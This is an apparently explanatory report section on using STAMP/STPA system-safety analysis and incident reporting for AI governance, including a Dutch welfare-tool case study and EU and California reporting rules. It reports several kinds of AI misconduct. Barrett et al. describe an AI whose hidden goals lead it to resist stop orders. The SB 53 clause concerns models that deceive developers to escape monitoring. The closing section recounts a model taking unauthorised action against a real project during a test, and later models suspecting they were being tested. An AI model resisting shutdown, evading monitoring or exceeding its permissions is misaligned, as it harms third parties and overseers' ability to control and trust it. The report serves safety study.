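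The technology industry does have one practice that connects findings to decisions. Site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large online services running, gives each service an "error budget" for failures such as downtime. When failures exceed the agreed threshold, engineers can delay new features. Executives can overrule them, but only with a written review, and they have agreed to the threshold beforehand. Kroll and colleagues use this practice to argue that safety management can apply to software. They point out that the comparison has limits. Error budgets accept some failures, while system safety tries to prevent defined losses altogether. Error budgets also work partly because outages hurt the company's own business. A company may feel much less pressure to correct harm to strangers, and they argue that in those cases the commitment has to come from outside, for example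 from regulation.

Their scepticism applies to the case for feedback too. They note that little research has examined whether better documentation improves safety, and they want evidence that audits reduce risk.

### Who decides what counts as harm

STPA begins with a list of losses. Engineers seldom argue about whether a plane crash belongs on it, but people do disagree about what counts as harm from AI. If they cannot agree on the losses, they will struggle to derive safety constraints or decide which incidents to report.

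Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested STPA on three real AI cases. The first was a linear model that a Dutch team was designing to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. The second was a Canadian project that used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, to set insulin doses without a human approving each one. The third was image generators that artists use to sketch storyboards for videos.

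| System | Some of the losses | One unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | A baby's death or injury; loss of patient privacy | The software gives a false alarm that misleads the doctor |
| Insulin dosing | A patient's death or injury; loss of comfort and autonomy | The pump does not release enough insulin |
| Storyboarding | Loss of creativity; loss of diversity | Developers set a safety filter so loosely that harmful images get through |

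Rismani and colleagues' adapted method, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), counts social harms as losses and makes conflicts between stakeholders' values explicit, though it does not settle them. They claim that because analysts must list the losses first, other people can see which harms were left out and object. Dobbe adds that such methods always impose power relationships, so the people a system may hurt should have a say in its design and controls.

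The case studies revealed faults that an audit of the model alone would miss. If a hospital requires its doctors to act on the sepsis warnings, the software in effect becomes a controller. The model could pass an accuracy audit even if doctors trusted it too much or misread its alerts. The analysis also revealed missing feedback between teams. Developers often train models on data that another group collected earlier, and have no channel for sending feedback to that group.

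The study shows that analysts can use STPA on quite different kinds of AI, but not that doing so made patients or artists safer. The lead author carried out the analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, and the co-authors reviewed them. They acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' values, and suggest that several people analyse each system and compare their lists. The study also covers only three cases, and Dobbe already advocated the approach.

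### A model with no fixed use

An engineer can specify how quickly an aircraft must slow down on landing because the task is well understood. The developer of a general-purpose model has no single use from which to derive constraints, since the model might draft a letter for one customer and answer a medical question for the next.

Dobbe considers this close to fatal because of what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Steel limits what an engineer can build, but software can grow until people no longer understand it. The worst problems come when nobody knows what the software should do, or what it must never do. Companies that build foundation models for other firms' products are also far removed from the people who know the settings where those products will run. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that many safety-critical settings may need simpler, more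 specialised models.

One way round the problem is to analyse a particular use. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary for an image generator, so they limited the analysis to making and publishing a storyboard. They could then identify the artist's prompt, the safety filters and the decision to publish as controls. This approach suits a company that uses a model for a specific purpose, but it is less helpful to the model's developer, who can't repeat the analysis for every possible customer.

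Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), working with the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact, took a more general approach. Their paper, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, models a human controller supervising a process that contains an AI, and lists how each part of the loop could fail. For example, the human may think much more slowly than the AI and so act too late. The controller may also have a wrong process model, in STAMP terms, by assuming that the AI has the goals its designers intended when it has different ones. The AI may then obey an order to stop only when that suits its actual goals.

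This list applies to many systems because it leaves the safety constraint blank for the user to fill in. Someone still has to say what the system must never do, so the list does not answer Dobbe's objection. The paper acknowledges that it covers only one simple arrangement, during operation, and leaves out interacting AI agents and the managers and regulators above the human controller. It also does not compare STPA with other methods. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), a separate study of the most capable models, found that STPA can identify causal factors that unstructured hazard analysis may miss.

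The objection weakens the case for analysis before release more than the case for feedback. A developer who cannot list a model's uses in advance has more reason to find out how people use it. But the developer cannot tell from user reports which uses are unacceptable unless someone has decided what counts as a loss.

### Rules that arrive late

Feedback to a regulator may achieve little if the technology has changed by the time new rules appear. Leveson notes that standards can take years to develop or change and may fall behind current practice. Parts of a system can also change at different speeds. Before the shootdown over northern Iraq, the Air Force had given its fighters new jam-resistant radios that could not communicate with the Army helicopters' older ones.

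Her usual remedy is to give responsibility to people lower in the safety control structure, who get information sooner and can add temporary controls while the slower levels catch up. Commanders could have told the fighter pilots to use an older type of radio, as they already did for other friendly aircraft. For AI, this would mean companies make the quick corrections.

But Leveson insists that managers who delegate still need feedback on the results. The official reports on the losses of a Milstar satellite and two Mars spacecraft all partly blamed a poor transition from "oversight" to "insight", in which managers set objectives and left more of the detail to others. Leveson also says that government must step in when companies are unwilling or unable to protect the public. A government will have trouble knowing when to step in if it isn't told about incidents.

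Barrett and colleagues list regulatory delay among the causes of missing safety constraints. Official guidance may be too vague to turn into operating limits, and each organisation may feel that setting them is someone else's job. In Tempe, for example, there were no detailed rules, so much of the responsibility for safe testing fell to Uber, which had no formal safety plan. Because rules can be delayed, safety shouldn't depend on them alone, but regulators should still be kept informed.

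### Present harms and future systems

System-safety writers disagree about which dangers from AI deserve attention. Kroll and colleagues reject questions that treat risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, or that concern hypothetical inventions such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people across most intellectual work. They think these questions distract from how risk arises in specific, real systems, and they want AI safety to focus on harms happening now, especially to marginalised communities. They also accuse the existential-risk community of ignoring what safety science has learned.

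Barrett and colleagues use that same science to study loss of control, from present-day failures to human extinction. STAMP's broad definition of a loss permits this. They also see companies as a loose precedent, because a chief executive controls an organisation that is collectively far more capable than any one person. They grant that an AI might differ in speed and in how widely it could deceive people. They say it is an open question whether their framework applies to AGI, and that there is no evidence yet. If an AGI were uncontrollable, no safety control structure would work, but modelling one might show designers that they should not build the system.

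Leveson's theory gives no basis for choosing between these priorities. It supports Kroll and colleagues on one practical point, since only a system in use can provide feedback from operation. But STPA is meant to find dangers before a loss, and waiting for an incident makes little sense if the first one could be irreversible. Both groups look for causes in organisations and regulation as well as in the model.

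Even for present systems, Kroll and colleagues leave open whether STAMP transfers to AI. Its techniques may need to change for software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following a written specification. Translating social harms into engineering terms may also lose much of what matters about them. The more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people may mistake passing it for proof of safety. Kroll and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how such methods perform inside the organisations that use them. Their performance will be hard to measure, because an unsafe system can still go a year without an accident.

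## Does information from AI incidents lead to corrections?

An unsafe system may make smaller mistakes long before it causes an accident. Whether anyone corrects their cause depends on who learns of them. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide welfare claims. They looked for the places where information about such mistakes could get lost in a Dutch municipality.

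### A welfare tool in a Dutch municipality

Avola is a business rule engine. Its developers turn welfare legislation into rules, legal experts validate them, and the software applies them to an applicant's records. It does not learn from data. Avola recommends a decision to a caseworker, who makes the final decision. The municipality lists Avola as high risk in its public register of the algorithms it uses.

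The researchers, who include Dobbe, wanted to know how much of the system around Avola an outsider could work out from that register. The eight participants were four municipal employees, two ombudsman staff (who mediate disputes between citizens and the municipality) and two advisers from civil society organisations. No caseworker, welfare applicant or developer took part. Six participants attended one of two three-hour workshops, where they corrected and extended a printed map of the system, first alone and then together. The researchers then merged the six maps and carried out the STPA themselves.

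Each group filled different gaps in the map. The municipal employees added the aldermen, who approve or reject such tools before they go into use. The civil society advisers added routes for complaints that the register leaves out, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked what the incident reports about Avola contained and what anyone did in response.

One scenario in the analysis follows a wrongful refusal through the complaints procedure. Some links in this scenario have more evidence than others.

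| Link in the scenario | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Avola recommends refusing an eligible applicant, perhaps because a record is out of date, and the caseworker agrees | Hypothetical, though ombudsman staff raised out-of-date records as a possible problem |
| The applicant complains, and the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case | An interview with a municipal employee |
| Staff settle the complaint without comparing it with others | The researchers' supposition |
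| No error figures reveal a pattern either | The municipality's own impact assessment |
| Nobody asks the contractor to change the software | Follows if nobody has seen a pattern |
| The contractor leaves the error in place, and Avola repeats it | Follows if nobody has asked for a change |

Harm could occur this way, but nobody has shown that it did. The researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the impact assessment. They add that the contractor may evaluate the software rigorously even if the assessment doesn't include that evaluation.

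The missing error figures are the best-documented gap in the feedback from incidents to corrections. The assessment form includes a question about which error metrics the municipality used to evaluate Avola. The answer was that "it happens", but is "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Nobody can check this without a count, though it may well be true. The researchers attributed the thin answer to a lack of expertise or resources.

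Pooling complaints is important for a tool like this because a wrong rule gives the same wrong answer to everyone in the same circumstances. A caseworker who handles one complaint may correct that decision and assume the mistake was a one-off, while someone who saw twenty similar complaints would suspect the rule. The municipality has an employee who commissions changes to Avola, so it can act, but in the scenario it lacks the observations it needs to know when a change is necessary.

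The municipality may already have some of the data it needs. One of the civil society advisers suggested that caseworkers might hesitate to overrule Avola if they are short of time and have to justify doing so in writing. If they do write such justifications, the municipality could count the recorded cases in which a professional thought the software was wrong.

Outsiders would struggle to find the pattern for the municipality. The register shows that the municipality carried out an impact assessment, but not what the assessment found. The assessment mentions "legal tests" before release without describing them, so an ombudsman who obtained it still could not tell how the software puts the law into practice. The register may be more useful inside the organisation. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier research that found that compiling a register pushes public bodies to take stock of their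 algorithms and the risks.

The ombudsman staff doubted that mapping the system would help them and added the least to the maps. One called the systems view "a completely different way of thinking" from their own work, which starts with the person affected. The other noted that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. De Troya and colleagues concede that system maps cannot convey the human story.

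The feedback argument is limited, as the doubt suggests, because someone who has wrongly lost benefits needs that decision reversed, and correcting next year's software does not reverse it. But an ombudsman could settle every case fairly and still leave the faulty rule in place for the next applicant. A complaints procedure therefore has to reverse wrong decisions and also correct the rule that produced them. The researchers' scenario concerns the correction, which is easier to neglect.

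### What companies must report

A municipality can search its own files for errors, but a regulator mostly depends on others to report them. New laws in the European Union, California and New York require some reports about AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares what triggers a report under each law. It does not compare the laws with Leveson's loop, so the comparison below is this report's own.

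Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems. California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); death or injury from a loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk |
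| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Events without harm | Mostly excluded | Included under the clause on deception |

The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a safety incident. An earlier version tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. The shared definition should make it easier to pool the two states' reports.

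The EU has a separate reporting duty for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable models. The European Commission has published a template for those reports. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 concerns the same systems, so its reports will probably be delayed too.

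These triggers would exclude much of what Leveson wants organisations to learn from. For example, a law that requires reports only after death or serious damage would probably not have covered the earlier incidents with Shell's new catalyst. The clause on deception is a narrow exception. A developer may have to report a model that evaded its monitoring even if nobody got hurt, but the clause covers only deception aimed at the developer and excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

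Avola shows the same problem at the other end of the scale. If the AI Act covers a rule-based tool at all, a wrongful refusal of benefits would count under Article 73 only as a breach of fundamental rights law, and someone would have to recognise that breach in what looks like an ordinary complaint.

Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue for mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses. One argument for this is that some harms look trivial one at a time but become severe when added together. The objection is that companies would have to write many more reports and officials would have to read them. Aviation's ASRS relies on voluntary reports, which suggests that lawmakers need not require reports of every near miss. But AI has no widely used system for collecting near misses, and Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how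 to help members of the public report problems they may lack the technical knowledge to describe.

Submitting a report on time also completes only the second step of Leveson's loop, the collection of data. In California, reports normally go to the Office of Emergency Services, which can prepare for a disaster, but the fault is likely to be in something that only the developer can change. Other developers may have the same fault, and they learn of it only if the authority that receives the report analyses it and passes on the lesson. The loop failed at this stage before the Three Mile Island accident, so a reporting deadline would not have helped.

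The EU's forms support analysis somewhat. The Commission has companies report in several stages. In the first report, a company states what went wrong and the likely cause, and it can give its final account of the causes later. This is sensible because a company with two days to report is unlikely to understand what happened. Leveson would object if the final report's search for a "root cause" ended with one faulty component.

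The forms collect less information about whether the correction worked. The Commission asks for an incident's end date but does not define it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that it could mean the day the company fixed the system, the day the harm stopped, or the day someone remedied the harm. These dates can be far apart. If Avola's contractor corrected a rule in March, people whom the software had wrongly refused in January could still be without benefits in June. An official who saw only the end date could not tell which event it referred to, and even a date for the fix would not show that the fix had worked.

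### Noticing incidents and learning from them

Someone has to notice an incident before a company can report it. AI companies use several layers of automated checks to detect incidents. Fast filters screen a model's inputs and outputs during use. Slower classifiers examine flagged content more closely, and periodic log reviews look for failures that the real-time checks missed. These layers cover far more traffic than people could read, but they can also raise more alerts than staff can comfortably check.

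Automated monitors still miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues of production incidents in cloud services that give customers access to generative AI models. People, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of those incidents. The figure covers problems in running a service, not harm to the public. Monitors could well miss a larger share of harms from misleading answers, because an operator can usually tell whether its service is working more easily than whether an answer misled someone.

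Some harms are spread so thinly that neither the developer nor the company using the model can detect them. Only the people affected can then detect them, and they may complain to the company, go to the police or talk to a journalist. Public databases record some of these cases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that scans reputable news media, and the AI Incident Database also accepts reports from the public. These databases can reveal incidents that a company missed or kept quiet about, but they are less likely to include a refused welfare claim that never made the news.

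The evidence may also be split between the model's developer, the cloud company that hosts it and the firm that built a product on it. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety frameworks of eleven AI developers to see what they promise to monitor after release. Six explicitly offered channels for reporting problems, and about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents and investigating them. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly covered ways of tracing outputs to their source once a model is in use elsewhere. The companies may do more than they publish, but outsiders can't rely on commitments that aren't public.

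Investigators need both technical logs and organisational records. The logs show what users did and what actions an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with some independence) took. The organisational records show who approved a change, which safeguards were supposed to be in place and what the company had assumed about the risks. These records are close to what Leveson wants in a safety information system, and without them investigators are likely to look no further than the software. Keeping the logs creates a privacy risk, because attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after companies remove names.

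Researchers have begun to develop methods for investigating single incidents. Ezell and colleagues (2025) trace an AI agent's failure to three kinds of factor: how developers built and trained it, the setting it worked in (including the tools it could use), and errors such as misinterpreting a request. They also specify which logs an investigator would need. An investigator using CAST would also look beyond the agent and its immediate setting, and ask why managers had given it those tools and what the regulator knew.

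Patterns across incidents are harder to find because people classify incidents in different ways. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, which is reasonable because some cover causes and others cover harms. But nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, so it is difficult to say how often a cause recurs. People also haven't agreed on how to count incidents. If one wrong rule leads Avola to refuse many applicants, that could be one incident or many.

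Most of the cross-incident research that Sidhu and colleagues describe looks for recurring kinds of harm or harms that developers had not expected. Richards and colleagues (2025) come closer to the later steps of the loop by studying who took responsibility after AI incidents and how they responded. Even when we know that a company responded, we may not know whether its response worked.

### An incident at the UK AI Security Institute

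In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against a real software project during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI said in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it had found no resulting harm. The EU and California definitions would probably not have required a report, because the attempt failed and it targeted outsiders rather than the developer.

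AISI investigated the incident and said it was sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests, and it reported making these changes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic described changes to its own containment and monitoring in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

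The feedback therefore led to action, but the effect on the models is harder to check. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that later Claude models took fewer unauthorised actions in simulated tests. Those models also suspected more often that the researchers were testing their alignment (whether they act as intended), so the researchers could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.
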